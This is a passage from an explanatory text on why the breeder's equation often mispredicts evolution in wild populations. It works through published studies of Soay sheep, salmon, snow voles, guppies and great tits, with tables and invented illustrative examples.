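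Deaths before measurement can cause a different error. If calves with genes for large antlers died more often before they grew any, a study of adult stags would miss selection against those genes. Biologists call the animals that die before they can be measured the invisible fraction. Kruuk and colleagues (2008) describe an example in side-blotched lizards, in which genes for larger clutches were associated with better juvenile survival in females but worse survival in males. Measuring clutch size in adults could not have revealed this. Researchers can sometimes recover part of the missing information from the surviving relatives of animals that died young.

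### Tests that need no pedigree

Many field studies have no pedigree but have measured the same animals in several years. In *The use of multi-response models to improve inferences about natural selection*, Dobson, Pick and colleagues show how to use these repeated measurements to look for confounding. They split the trait's variation into differences between individuals, differences between years or places, and changes within individuals, and estimate a separate selection gradient for each. The ordinary gradient is the average of these gradients, weighted by each component's share of the trait's variance.

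If the trait itself affects fitness, it should not matter why an animal is large, so all three gradients should be equal. The following invented figures show what happens when they are not:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | Trait affects fitness | Good years also raise fitness directly | Only size relative to rivals matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between individuals | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
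| Between years | 30% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Within individuals | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary gradient | | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

In the fourth column, good years make animals larger and help them breed, so the ordinary gradient is 60% too high. In the last column, animals compete only with others alive in the same year. A good year that enlarges every stag's antlers gives none of them an advantage, so the gradient between years is zero and the ordinary gradient is too low. Dobson and colleagues correct for this by removing the variation between years, which gives 0.14/0.7 = 0.20. Measurement error can also make the gradients differ, because it mainly weakens the gradient within individuals.

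Equal gradients do not prove that the trait causes the differences in fitness. A stag may live on good grazing all his life, which would affect the gradient between individuals. Suppose half the variance between individuals is inherited and half comes from lasting differences in nutrition. If the inherited part has a gradient of 0 and the nutritional part has a gradient of 0.40, their average is 0.20. If the other two gradients are also 0.20, the figures match those in the third column, where the trait does affect fitness. To distinguish the cases, researchers need information about relatedness, or an experiment that changes nutrition or the trait directly.

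## Soay sheep and Atlantic salmon: two predictions from the same data

Researchers with a large enough pedigree can calculate both h²S and the genetic covariance of trait and fitness from the same animals. Morrissey and colleagues (2012) did this for the Soay sheep of St Kilda, a group of islands off north-west Scotland. The breeder's equation predicted that the sheep would become heavier, and the secondary theorem predicted almost no change, but the sheep had become lighter.

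### The flock on Hirta

Soay sheep are a primitive breed that has lived on the island of Soay since prehistoric times. In 1932 people moved 107 of them to the neighbouring island of Hirta, whose last residents had recently left. Biologists have studied the sheep around Hirta's Village Bay since 1985. They tag most lambs soon after birth, catch and measure much of the flock each August, and search for dead sheep in winter.

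Morrissey and colleagues analysed weight, the length of a bone in the hind leg and, in rams, horn length and scrotal circumference. They had 4,337 measurements of weight from 1,829 sheep and slightly more measurements of leg length, but had scrotal circumferences for only 114 rams. Field observers had identified the mothers of 4,373 lambs, and genetic markers identified the fathers of 2,253.

They measured a sheep's relative fitness as the number of lambs it produced in its lifetime, divided by the average for its sex. They had this figure for 2,114 sheep, of which 1,608 left no recorded lambs. Inherited differences accounted for only 2.6% of the variance in relative fitness, but this was statistically significant, so a genetic response was possible.

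Because the biologists weighed many sheep more than once, an animal model could divide the differences in weight into breeding values, lasting differences that are not inherited, and changes within a sheep from one August to another. A lamb that fed badly and stayed small all its life would contribute to the lasting, non-inherited differences. The model also removed the effects of age, sex, mother, year of birth and year of measurement.

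### The forecasts for weight and leg length

For weight, the three variances were 1.50, 8.10 and 10.2, and the selection differential was 7.52 kg. The breeder's equation therefore gives

h² = 1.50/(1.50 + 8.10 + 10.2) = 0.076
R = 0.076 × 7.52 = 0.57 kg per generation

An S of 7.52 kg is 1.7 standard deviations, about what a breeder would get by breeding only from the heaviest 11% of animals. Selection can be this strong on Hirta because about a quarter of the sheep produce all the recorded lambs.

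The genetic covariance between weight and relative fitness was −0.011 kg, with a standard error of 0.407, so the secondary theorem predicts almost no change in weight. For leg length, the breeder's equation predicts a gain of 1.58 mm (heritability was 0.21 and S was 7.48 mm), but the secondary theorem predicts a loss of 1.09 mm.

| Predicted change per generation (standard error) | Breeder's equation, one trait | Breeder's equation, four traits | Secondary theorem |
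|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | +0.57 (0.25) | +0.55 (0.32) | −0.01 (0.41) |
| Leg length (mm) | +1.58 (0.53) | +1.39 (0.82) | −1.09 (1.28) |
| Horn length (mm) | +12.2 (5.3) | +5.5 (4.4) | +12.6 (9.1) |
| Scrotal circumference (mm) | +1.6 (1.3) | +7.6 (2.1) | +4.9 (4.1) |

The standard errors are too large to conclude from these forecasts alone that the two equations disagree. The approximate 95% interval for the secondary theorem's forecast of weight is −0.8 to +0.8 kg, which includes the +0.57 kg predicted by the breeder's equation.

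Rausher's test is more informative. Morrissey and colleagues compared the slope of fitness on breeding values with its slope on lasting, non-inherited differences. Dividing their covariances by the corresponding variances gives slopes for weight of about −0.01 per kilogram on the inherited part and 0.93 on the non-inherited part. A sheep that was a kilogram heavier for lasting reasons other than its genes therefore had almost as many extra lambs as the average sheep produces in its lifetime, while one that was a kilogram heavier because of its genes had no advantage. For leg length, the slopes were −0.06 and 0.17 per millimetre.

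To test these differences without using predicted breeding values, Morrissey and colleagues fitted one model in which the two slopes could differ and another that forced them to be equal. If the slopes were equal, a difference as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 5% of the time for weight and about 0.06% of the time for leg length. Only the difference for leg length would remain significant after correcting for testing three traits. Both calculations assume normally distributed residuals, which is a poor assumption for fitness when three quarters of the animals score zero. For horn length, the slopes were close, at about 0.02 and 0.03, and the two forecasts are nearly the same.

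S excludes any association between weight and fitness that comes from differences between birth years, so a run of good years cannot explain the discrepancy. Whatever makes the forecast too high must also vary among sheep born in the same year.

### How a missing trait misleads the forecast

Suppose fitness depends on a measured trait z and on another trait, y, that nobody has measured:

w = 1 + β_z(z − z̄) + β_y(y − ȳ) + ε

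where ε is luck. Let C_P be the covariance between the two traits and C_A the covariance between their breeding values. V_P and V_A are the variances for z. Then

S = V_Pβ_z + C_Pβ_y
R = V_Aβ_z + C_Aβ_y
h²S − R = β_y(h²C_P − C_A)

The breeder's equation is correct only if y has no effect on fitness or C_A/C_P equals h². In the special case of an environmental covariance, C_A is zero because y is something the animals do not inherit, such as good grazing.

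In an invented flock, let z be size and y be resistance to parasites, each with a variance of 1. Well-fed animals are larger and more resistant, but genes for large size divert resources from resistance. Let h² be 0.4, the phenotypic covariance C_P be −0.1 and the additive genetic covariance C_A be −0.3, and let the selection gradients be 0.3 on size and 0.4 on resistance. The selection differential S is then 0.3 − 0.04 = 0.26, and the breeder's equation predicts an increase in size of 0.10. The true response is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0. Large size improves survival here, but the genes for it reduce survival through parasites as much as they improve it through size.

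Morrissey and colleagues could not tell which kind of missing factor was affecting the sheep on Hirta. Some unmeasured condition may raise both size and fitness, while size itself has no effect on fitness. Or larger size may improve fitness, as in the invented flock, while selection on a genetically correlated trait cancels the expected evolutionary increase in size. Both factors could also be present.

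### Why more traits did not help

The usual remedy is to measure more traits and use the multivariate breeder's equation. On Hirta, using all four traits changed the forecast for weight only from 0.57 to 0.55 kg. All four traits measure size or male anatomy. If the missing factor is food or some disadvantage of growing, controlling for leg and horn length does not control for it.

The multivariate equation can also carry an error from one trait to another through their genetic covariance. Between scrotal circumference and weight this covariance was 16.2, and the gradient on weight was 0.436 per kilogram. Selection on weight therefore adds

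16.2 × 0.436 = 7.1 mm

to the forecast for scrotal circumference, which is nearly all of the 7.6 mm predicted. If the gradient on weight reflects something other than the effect of weight, most of this forecast is wrong too. The estimated covariance is also unreliable, since it implies a genetic correlation of 1.13, and a correlation cannot exceed 1.

Adding traits to the breeder's equation moved its prediction for horn length away from that of the secondary theorem. Morrissey and colleagues attribute this to the negative genetic correlation between horn and leg length, together with a faulty estimate of selection on leg length. Judging by their figures, however, most of the drop in the prediction occurs because holding the other traits constant halves the gradient on horn length, from about 0.019 to 0.009 per millimetre. Selection on leg length changes the prediction for horns by only −19.0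 × 0.018 = −0.3 mm.

A model with more traits can thus be worse than one with fewer. Its standard errors will not show this, because they measure only sampling error and are calculated as if the researchers had left out nothing that matters.

### The dispute over which equation to use

Morrissey and colleagues (2010) recommended wider use of the secondary theorem in field studies because it requires fewer assumptions. But using it requires a pedigree, lifetime records of reproduction, and a population with measurable genetic variance in fitness. In the sheep study, its standard errors were 1.6 to 3 times those of the one-trait breeder's equation. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the precision of the breeder's equation would take roughly three to nine times as many sheep.

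The secondary theorem is also hard to use for forecasting in new conditions because it does not identify the causes of evolutionary change. If winters on Hirta become milder, a biologist who knows only that Cov(a, w) was about zero from 1985 to 2010 cannot predict its future value.

The breeder's equation is better suited to such questions because it "separates the ecology from the genetics", as *The 'algebra of evolution'* (Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, 2020) puts it. S covers the ecology and h² the genetics, so a researcher who understands why large sheep survive can estimate how a mild winter would change S and then make a new forecast. But this works only if S measures the effect of size, which is in doubt.

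Hajduk and colleagues compared the two equations to look for causes in a study of superb fairy-wrens in Canberra, with data on 3,808 nestlings over 26 breeding seasons. About 40% of fledglings died in the four weeks after leaving the nest, and heavier nestlings were more likely to survive. The standardised gradient was 0.108 for weight as measured but −0.025 for its inherited part, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.11. They infer that something other than weight caused the differences in survival. In particular, chicks were heavier and survived better at certain times of the season and in certain years. The intervals of the two gradients overlap, so the evidence that they differ is only moderate.

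Path analysis is a more ambitious way to study causes. The researcher specifies which traits affect which others, estimates each effect, and combines the effects along every route from the trait to fitness. Janeiro, Henshaw and colleagues (2025) applied it to female Soay lambs in *An early-life survival and reproductive trade-off shapes selection on body size*. Michael Morrissey was one of the researchers, so the dispute is not really between two fixed camps.

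Some ewes become pregnant at five or six months old, and heavy lambs are much more likely to do so. A ewe lamb of average weight had a 50% chance of surviving her first year if she was not pregnant, but only 24% if she was. Of the 914 early pregnancies that the biologists recorded between 1991 and 2015, only 36 produced a lamb that survived its own first winter.

Early pregnancy is therefore the kind of trait that was missing from the 2012 analysis. Genes that make lambs heavier also tend to promote early pregnancy, which lowers survival. But this loss is too small to explain the failed forecast. Janeiro and colleagues estimate that one extra kilogram would raise a lamb's lifetime fitness by 29% if it did not affect pregnancy, and by 26% when it does. The loss grows sharply when the island is crowded, but the total effect of weight on fitness remains positive at every population density they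 examined.

The result also depends on the causal diagram. If an unmeasured condition makes some lambs both heavy and healthy, the estimated path from weight to survival will be too strong, as S would be. The analysis cannot rule this out because it used the lambs' measured weights, not their breeding values. Path analysis can show how a known trade-off works, but it doesn't identify relevant traits missing from the diagram.

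The secondary theorem is the better choice for estimating genetic change in a wild population under the conditions of the study, wherever the data allow it. To estimate change under any other conditions, researchers need a causal account of selection, which they can check with Rausher's test.

### What happened to the sheep's weight

The flock's later history provides a check on both forecasts. Alastair Wilson and colleagues reported in 2007 that adult weight fell by 100 to 200 grams a year between 1985 and 2005, while predicted breeding values rose by 5 to 10 grams a year. Hadfield, Wilson and colleagues re-analysed the data in 2010 in *The Misuse of BLUP in Ecology and Evolution*. BLUP, or best linear unbiased prediction, is the standard method for predicting breeding values. The upward trend in breeding values was about the same size, but it was no longer statistically significant once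 they allowed for the uncertainty in the predictions.

Hunter, Ashraf and colleagues returned to the question in *Using genomic prediction to detect microevolutionary change of a quantitative trait* (2022), with ten more years of data and a different way of predicting breeding values. They estimated how much each of 35,882 genetic markers across the genome was associated with weight in 1,168 sheep that had both genotypes and adult weights. They then added up these effects to predict breeding values for another 5,627 sheep that had genotypes but no adult weights. A lamb that died young could therefore have a predicted breeding value that was unaffected by its own nutrition.

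Between 1990 and 2015, the average predicted breeding value for adult weight rose by 0.011 kg a year, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.020. A pedigree analysis gave an estimate of 0.015 kg a year. Over the whole study, however, adult weight itself fell by 0.067 kg a year. Hunter and colleagues tested whether drift could explain the genetic trend by simulating inheritance through the pedigree 1,000 times without selection. Drift alone produced a rise at least as large as the observed one in 2% to 6% of comparisons, depending on the method. Selection for greater weight is therefore the more likely explanation, though drift is still possible.

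The genetic gain is about 0.04 kg per generation if a generation takes four years, and less if it is shorter. The breeder's equation predicted 0.57 kg, about 13 times as much. The real trend may be larger than the estimate, because predicted breeding values tend to lie closer to the average than true ones. Even three times the estimate, though, would be less than a quarter of the forecast. The breeder's equation apparently predicted the right direction but greatly overestimated the size of the change. The secondary theorem's prediction of −0.01 kg has the wrong sign but is much closer, and the estimated gain is well within that prediction's standard error.

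Neither forecast explains why the sheep shrank. Ozgul, Tuljapurkar and colleagues (2009) addressed this question in *The Dynamics of Phenotypic Change and the Shrinking Sheep of St. Kilda*, using a version of the Price equation for populations of mixed ages. *The evolution of labile traits in sex- and age-structured populations* describes the method as dividing the change in a trait's average into parts, including selection through survival, selection through reproduction, growth, changes in the population's age structure, and differences between offspring and parents. Ecological processes accounted for most of the trend in weight, and selection for little of it.

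Two of these processes counteracted selection. Young ewes cannot bear lambs as large as they themselves were at birth. Tim Coulson, one of the researchers, says in *Climate change and the mystery of the shrinking sheep* (2009) that this transmission bias explains why the sheep had not grown larger, but not why they were shrinking, which he attributes to climate change. An article with the same title in National Geographic reports that lambs were gaining about 93 grams less in their first year than they had 20 years earlier. Winters had become milder, so small, slow-growing lambs that would once have died could survive and lower the average.

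The three studies agree that selection was not making the flock heavier at anything like the rate the breeder's equation predicted, and that the decline in weight had mostly ecological causes. They differ on whether genetic change was zero or slightly positive, but the 2012 estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain as small as the one Hunter and colleagues found. Ozgul and colleagues' method cannot settle this question because it tracks measured weights, and the difference it calculates between offspring and parents mixes what lambs inherit with the effects of the conditions in which they grow up. The three studies also draw on much the same flock, so they are not independent evidence.

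*Climate warming and Bergmann's rule through time* argues that the decrease in size was not an evolutionary response, because selection on size was positive. The conclusion is probably right, but the reason is weak. The breeder's equation failed in these sheep because positive selection on measured size revealed little about selection on the genes. The rising breeding values are better evidence that the decrease was not evolutionary.

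### Salmon in the Burrishoole

O'Sullivan, Aykanat and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population*, made the same comparison in Atlantic salmon from the Burrishoole, a river system in western Ireland. Most of these fish spend two years in fresh water and one winter at sea, then return to spawn at age four. Traps on the two short rivers below one of the lakes catch every fish passing in either direction.

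The researchers used genetic markers to link adults from nine spawning years between 1977 and 1989 with their offspring. They measured fitness as the number of offspring that returned from the sea as adults. They had data on 1,185 females but only 302 males, too few for the genetic analysis.

Larger females had more returning offspring. The selection gradient was 0.23, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.34, and the heritability of length was also 0.23. The other results, in standard deviations of body length per generation, were as follows:

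| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Breeder's equation | 0.05 | just above 0 to 0.10 |
| Secondary theorem | −0.004 | −0.21 to 0.10 |
| Observed genetic change | 0.002 | −0.03 to 0.04 |

The secondary theorem's estimate is very close to the observed change, but this is weak evidence because the estimate's interval contains the breeder's equation's entire interval. The study also covers only three generations. At 0.05 standard deviations per generation, the salmon's average size would have increased by only 0.15 standard deviations, which is hard to detect. O'Sullivan and colleagues say they cannot rule out a real increase in size that both equations would predict.

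The test of the two slopes supports the secondary theorem somewhat more. The slope of fitness on the non-inherited part of length exceeded the slope on the inherited part by 0.43, with a 94% probability that the difference was above zero. The 95% interval, from −0.21 to 1.7, still includes zero.

The genetic variance of fitness provides another check. A genetic covariance cannot be larger than the square root of the product of the two genetic variances. These were 0.26 for length and 0.003 for fitness, so the largest possible response is

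√(0.26 × 0.003) = 0.028 standard deviations

which is only about half of what the breeder's equation predicts. But the interval for the genetic variance of fitness extends up to 0.57, which would allow a response more than ten times as large.

Male body length is one candidate for the missing trait. Sons inherit genes for length from their mothers, and the selection gradient in males was only 0.07, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.26. If the same genes affect length in both sexes and large males have no advantage, the predicted response halves to about 0.025 per generation, which is within the interval for the observed genetic change. O'Sullivan and colleagues tried to estimate the genetic correlation between the sexes, but their model did not converge.

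The salmon may also have an invisible fraction, if genes for fast growth make young fish more likely to die at sea. Fish from a local hatchery have spawned in the river, and their genes could have shifted the average length in either direction.

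## Snow voles and guppies: genetic change hidden by a changing environment

The Soay sheep became lighter even though their genes for weight probably changed slightly in the other direction. Biologists call this cryptic evolution, a genetic change hidden by an opposite change in the environment. *The stagnation paradox* credits the name to Juha Merilä and colleagues, who studied the declining body condition of the flycatchers on Gotland. According to *Adaptation to a novel family environment involves both apparent and cryptic phenotypic changes*, the decline probably happened because warmer springs left the nestlings fewer caterpillars to eat.

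### Splitting an observed change

If breeding values, a, and environmental effects, e, are both measured from the population's average at the start of a study, the later change in the average is

Δz̄ = Δā + Δē

The observed change is the change in average breeding value plus the change in the average environmental effect.

Suppose the trout in a lake average 500 g, and ten years later 490 g. A biologist who kept a stock of the original trout raises their descendants in the same tanks as descendants of the later trout, and the later stock grows 15 g heavier. The genetic change Δā is then +15 g and the observed change Δz̄ is −10 g, so the environmental change Δē must be −25 g. If the breeder's equation had forecast a 15 g rise, it would have been right about the genetic change and would look wrong only because the lake had become a worse place to grow.

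The split is less clear if genes have different effects in different environments. If some variants increase size only when food is plentiful, Δā depends on how much the biologist feeds the fish. Changes in the make-up of the population can also shift an average, and *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* gives age structure and sex ratio as examples. Researchers usually correct for these changes before applying the identity.

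Field measurements give only Δz̄, so a claim of cryptic evolution needs a separate estimate of Δā. The best estimates come from common-garden experiments, like the one with the trout, in which researchers rear animals from the original and later populations under identical conditions. Breeding values predicted from genetic markers, as in the sheep, are next best. Those predicted from a pedigree are weaker because they can contain environmental error.

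A genetic trend may also be due to drift, which researchers can test for with simulations like those used for the sheep. Immigrants can change the average breeding value too, as *Climate warming and Bergmann's rule through time* points out.

### Snow voles near Churwalden

Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues (2017), in *Bigger Is Fitter*, studied snow voles (*Chionomys nivalis*) on a rocky slope in the Swiss Alps, about 2,030 metres above sea level. Between 2006 and 2014 they captured 937 voles a total of 3,382 times and used DNA markers to identify parents. Adults weighed 41.7 g on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2 g, and the generation time was 1.2 years.

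Heavier voles survived better and had more young per year. The selection differential was 0.86 g and the heritability of mass was 0.21, so the breeder's equation predicts a gain of 0.18 g per generation, or 0.15 g per year. Bonnet and colleagues estimated the gain at 0.17 g after allowing for the uncertainty in both inputs.

| Change in body mass (g per year) | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
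| Breeder's equation | +0.17 | 0.07 to 0.28 |
| Observed average | +0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Secondary theorem | −0.29 | −0.55 to −0.07 |
| Trend in predicted breeding values | −0.07 | −0.16 to 0.01 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the nearly flat average does not by itself refute the breeder's equation. The evidence against it is the negative genetic covariance between mass and fitness, which was −0.29 g per year, or about −0.35 g per generation. Since S was +0.86 g, the non-inherited part of the association must have been about +1.2 g. Dividing each part by its variance gives the two slopes in Rausher's test. An extra gram of inherited mass went with about 8% fewer offspring than average, and an extra gram from any other source with about 7% more. The slope on the inherited part was close to zero in the sheep, but here it had the opposite sign to the slope on the rest.

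The environmental part of the voles' mass rose by 0.08 + 0.29 = 0.37 g per year if the secondary theorem's figure is right, or by 0.15 g per year if the trend in predicted breeding values is right. The cause is unknown, but the population shrank during the study, so each vole may have had more food.

The evidence for the direction of the genetic change is fairly good. Both estimates are negative, and in simulations drift had a less than 1% probability of producing the change estimated with the secondary theorem. The size of the change is much less certain, because one estimate is four times the other and the interval of the smaller one includes zero. Predicted breeding values tend to follow the visible trend, which may explain part of the difference between the estimates. There was no common-garden experiment. The slope also received an average of 8.6 immigrants a year (Bonnet and Postma,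 2018, *Fluctuating selection and its (elusive) evolutionary consequences in a wild rodent population*). Immigrants with genes for low mass could have contributed to the trend in breeding values, but they are less likely to explain the negative covariance with fitness.

### Why heavy voles seemed fitter

Bonnet and colleagues calculated the genetic covariance of mass with survival and with reproduction at different ages. Among adults, both covariances were close to zero. Among juveniles, genes for high mass were associated with a lower chance of surviving the winter, even though juveniles that weighed more when caught were more likely to survive.

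The proposed explanation for this contradiction is that biologists catch young voles at different, unknown ages. Juveniles first leave the burrow at about three weeks old, when they weigh 12 to 20 g, but those caught late in the season can weigh up to 50 g. The biologists may therefore be comparing a three-week-old vole with a three-month-old one, which is heavier and also has less time left to survive before the next count. If every juvenile has an 80% chance of surviving each month until October, one caught in July at 18 g has a 51% chance of reaching October, while one caught in September at 35 g has an 80% chance. In this example, heavier juveniles are more likely to reach October even though mass has no effect on survival.

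Bonnet and colleagues suggest that voles with genes for a larger adult mass need longer to finish growing. The voles start to breed about 40 days after the snow melts, and the young must grow before it returns. A juvenile that is still growing at the first snowfall may have less energy to survive the winter. Selection would then favour voles that stop growing sooner and at a smaller size, especially among those born late in the season.

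Kruuk (2017), in *A new explanation for unexpected evolution in body size*, describes this as a case of two missing traits, age at capture and development time. The selection differential was positive largely because it reflected age, which voles do not inherit. The genetic response was negative because genes for a large final size were associated with slow development. Adding body length and tail length to the multivariate breeder's equation hardly changed the forecast, since neither trait is a proxy for age or development time.

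To test the explanation, Bonnet and colleagues fitted growth curves to 613 juveniles, estimating each one's birth date and the mass it would have reached as an adult, so that juveniles caught at different ages could be compared. A large predicted adult mass reduced survival more in voles born closer to the first snowfall. In 2006 and 2007, when the snow-free season was long, predicted adult mass had almost no effect on survival. From 2008 to 2014, the season was shorter, and voles with a smaller predicted adult mass survived better.

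The breeder's equation, applied to selection on predicted adult mass, forecasts a change of between −0.72 and −0.24 g per year, which includes the secondary theorem's estimate of −0.29. This agreement is encouraging but not an independent test. The researchers looked for a trait under negative selection after they knew that the genetic change was negative, and they assumed that predicted adult mass had the same genetic variance as measured mass. The comparison of long and short seasons also includes only two long seasons.

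The link between large size and slow development is probably the weakest step in this explanation. Bonnet and colleagues used a type of growth curve in which a vole gains a fixed fraction of its remaining growth each day. If that fraction is the same for all voles, one that will weigh 44 g and one that will weigh 36 g reach 95% of their adult masses at the same age. The larger one takes only about 7% longer to come within 2 g of its final mass. The estimated correlation between growth rate and adult mass was −0.08, too weak to add much to this delay. Bonnet and colleagues call their scenario partly speculative, and they could not test it with experiments on the slope. The negative genetic covariance does not depend on this explanation.

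Bonnet and Postma later followed the same population for 11 years, using mass divided by length to reduce the effect of age. Selection on this ratio varied from year to year, but the rate of genetic change stayed about the same. Such steady change is hard to explain by selection that began only in 2008. However, their simulations showed that drift could hide a link between selection and genetic change in a data set of this size.

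### Guppies in a filling stream

Trinidadian guppies (*Poecilia reticulata*) that live with many predators mature early and at a small size. Guppies living above waterfalls that keep most predators out mature later and at a larger size, and these differences are genetic. In 2008 and 2009, David Reznick and colleagues moved guppies from a site with many predators into four streams that had neither guppies nor their main predators. They expected the males to evolve towards a larger size at maturity, as guppies had in earlier introductions.

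In *Environmental Change, If Unaccounted, Prevents Detection of Cryptic Evolution* (2020), Potter, Bassar and colleagues analysed the first three years of data from one of these streams, the Lower Lalaja, where researchers caught and marked guppies every month. The data included the size at maturity and lifetime number of offspring of 851 males, and a pedigree of 1,506 fish. Average population density was 0.56 fish per square metre in the first year, 1.69 in the second and 2.55 in the third.

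Crowding leaves less food for each fish. In the dry season, each additional fish per square metre reduced the size at which males matured by 0.66 mm, with a smaller effect in the rainy season. But scarce food also seems to have favoured genes for maturing at a larger size, probably because larger guppies compete better for food. The rise in density therefore lowered the environmental part of the trait while raising the genetic part.

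In the stream, males matured at 17.7 mm on average at the start, 16.3 mm after two years and 17.4 mm after three. To measure the genetic part, the researchers collected juveniles each year from the stream and from the original population. They bred both groups in the laboratory for two generations, to remove effects of the wild environment and of mothers raised in it, and measured the grandsons. After three years, males from the introduced population matured about 0.5 mm larger than males from the original one. The identity gives

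Δē = Δz̄ − Δā ≈ −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7 mm

Data from the stream provide a check on this. Density was about the same at the end of the second and third years, so crowding should have reduced size by similar amounts. Males were about 1 mm larger at the end of the third year than a year earlier, compared with a genetic gain of 0.78 mm measured in the laboratory over the same period.

Laboratory conditions could exaggerate or reduce a genetic difference, but this difference did not depend on whether the fish got high or low rations. A common garden experiment cannot distinguish selection from drift, but comparing several streams can help. Reznick, Bassar and colleagues (2019), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedbacks Predict the Time Course of Rapid Life-History Evolution*, found that guppies in all four streams had evolved to mature later and at a larger size. Drift would be unlikely to shift all four populations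 in the expected direction, and barriers kept other guppies out. The guppies are therefore a much stronger case of cryptic evolution than the voles.

The timing also suggests that crowding was the cause. If guppies evolved because fewer predators were killing them, selection should have been strongest at the start. Reznick and colleagues instead found a delay of three years in the first pair of streams and two years in the second. The second pair started with three to six times as many fish per square metre as the first and reached peak density a year earlier.

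### What the usual methods reported without density

Potter and colleagues used the common-garden result to check three ways of estimating the genetic change from the stream data. They ran each method once without environmental measurements and once with density and season in the model. The table shows how far each estimate fell short of the genetic increase seen in the laboratory.

| Shortfall after three years, in mm (95% interval) | Density and season left out | Density and season included |
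|---|---|---|
| Breeder's equation | 0.22 (−0.20 to 0.62) | 0.34 (−0.07 to 0.73) |
| Secondary theorem | 0.93 (0.10 to 1.73) | 0.02 (−0.83 to 0.93) |
| Trend in predicted breeding values | 0.40 (0.04 to 0.78) | 0.19 (−0.20 to 0.59) |

Without density in the model, the secondary theorem gave the worst prediction, a decrease in size. The error came from estimating the genetic covariance that the theorem requires. Researchers have to estimate it by comparing relatives, and the relatives in this stream had lived under different conditions. Sons matured at densities about 40% higher than their fathers had, so fathers tended to be large and have many offspring, while their sons tended to be small and have few. If the model ignores density, the combination of large fathers and unsuccessful sons looks like evidence that genes for large size reduce fitness.

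Including density changed the estimated genetic covariance from −0.09 to +0.11 mm per generation. Both intervals include zero, so the stream data alone would not have been enough to determine the direction of genetic change. The breeder's equation was less sensitive to density but predicted at most about half of the genetic increase. Potter and colleagues suspect that it left out other traits that affect fitness and share genes with size at maturity.

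Before the correction, the guppies, like the voles, showed positive selection on the measured trait and a negative genetic covariance between that trait and fitness. Despite this similarity, changing density probably did not produce the voles' negative covariance, at least through differences between years, because Bonnet and colleagues included year in their model of mass and compared each vole's reproductive success with the average for its own sex and birth year. Their result also held when they scaled fitness in other ways. Differences in conditions within a summer could still have affected it.

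Including year in a model is not always a safe substitute for measuring the environment. Guppies have a generation time of about eight months, so some genetic change happens within a year, and Potter and colleagues warn that fitting a separate average for each year can lead researchers to mistake that change for environmental change. They recommend measuring the conditions that are likely to differ between relatives. In the Lower Lalaja, they had good reason to choose density and could check that choice against a common-garden experiment, but most field studies have no such experiment.

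## How common the failures are: the paradox of stasis

In the Lower Lalaja, guppies evolved while their average size hardly changed. In many other long-term studies, the breeder's equation predicted a response, but researchers found neither a visible response nor a hidden genetic one. Biologists call this the paradox of stasis. A trait is heritable and individuals with higher values leave more offspring, but the population's average does not rise as h²S predicts.

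Stasis can be absolute, meaning no change, or relative, meaning less change than predicted. It can also occur over short or long timescales. In *Evolvability, Stabilizing Selection, and the Problem of Stasis*, Hansen and Houle describe both field studies in which a trait such as clutch size fails to respond to selection over a few decades and groups of species that have barely diverged over tens of millions of years. A cause that explains stasis over decades may not explain it over millions of years.

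### What the reviews found

*Explaining stasis*, a 2001 review of studies of natural populations by Juha Merilä, Ben Sheldon and Loeske Kruuk, found remarkably few direct observations of evolution in progress, even though experiments in the wild had produced rapid responses. Pujol, Blanchet and colleagues (2018) concluded in *The Missing Response to Selection in the Wild* that predicted responses were still often missing. They consider a missing response the norm in long-term surveys, some of which have 70 years of data. Only a third of the adaptive trait changes detected in surveys were associated with a genetic response to selection.

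*The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* (2019) applies a stricter standard and finds fewer cases, counting only studies of wild vertebrates that properly allowed for the uncertainty in predicted breeding values. Three of these studies had found genetic change in line with selection that was shifting with the climate, in the plumage colour of collared flycatchers and the body size of Siberian jays and snow voles.

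These figures do not give a failure rate, which would require the number of forecasts that researchers made or could have made. Many stable traits pose no paradox because the equation predicts no change. Castellanos, Montero-Pau and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative genetic analysis of floral traits shows current limits but potential evolution*, measured two traits in Mediterranean gorse flowers. The area of the largest petal was under stabilising selection, which favours intermediate values, but its variation was not heritable. Flower weight was highly heritable but not under selection. The breeder's equation correctly predicts stasis in both. The paper also cites a review in which only about a third of studies found significant selection on floral traits.

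### Immigrants on Vlieland

Evans, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2026), in *Gene flow drives periods of both evolutionary stasis and change*, carried out a more systematic test with the great tits on the Dutch island of Vlieland. For each year from 1980 to 2023, they compared selection on clutch size with the genetic change that followed in the western and eastern woods. If clutch size itself caused the differences in success, about 11% of each year's selection differential should have become genetic change. This percentage is low partly because only females lay eggs, which halves the response.

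The observed figure was 3%, or 31% of what Evans and colleagues expected. When they left out newly arrived immigrants, it rose to 8%, or 74% of the expected value. Both ratios are imprecise, with 95% intervals of −64% to 136% for the first and −34% to 177% for the second.

To see how immigrants can cancel a response, let R be the genetic change among the residents and their offspring, m the share of next year's breeders that are new immigrants, and D the difference between the immigrants' average breeding value and the residents' average before selection. The total change is

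Δā = (1 − m)R + mD

If selection adds 0.02 eggs to the average clutch and 10% of the breeders are immigrants, the average does not change when the immigrants' breeding values are 0.18 eggs below the residents'. Immigration had a similar effect in the eastern woods before 1996, when genes for smaller clutches were becoming more common among the residents and immigrants brought in more genes for larger ones.

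Immigration also produced change without selection. From 1996 to 2003, researchers removed the eggs of females that laid large clutches in the west and of females that laid small clutches in the east. This reversed the genetic difference between the two areas, which showed that clutch size could evolve. The new difference disappeared within eight years of the experiment's end, although natural selection was weak and, if anything, favoured keeping it. Evans and colleagues estimate that without immigrants, clutch size would have stayed almost constant in the east and continued to shrink in the west.

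Gene flow is therefore a good candidate explanation for stasis wherever immigrants are common, and many bird studies leave it out of their forecasts. It cannot explain every case, because the breeder's equation also predicted too much change in the Soay sheep on Hirta, where no sheep arrive from outside.

### Selection that changes direction

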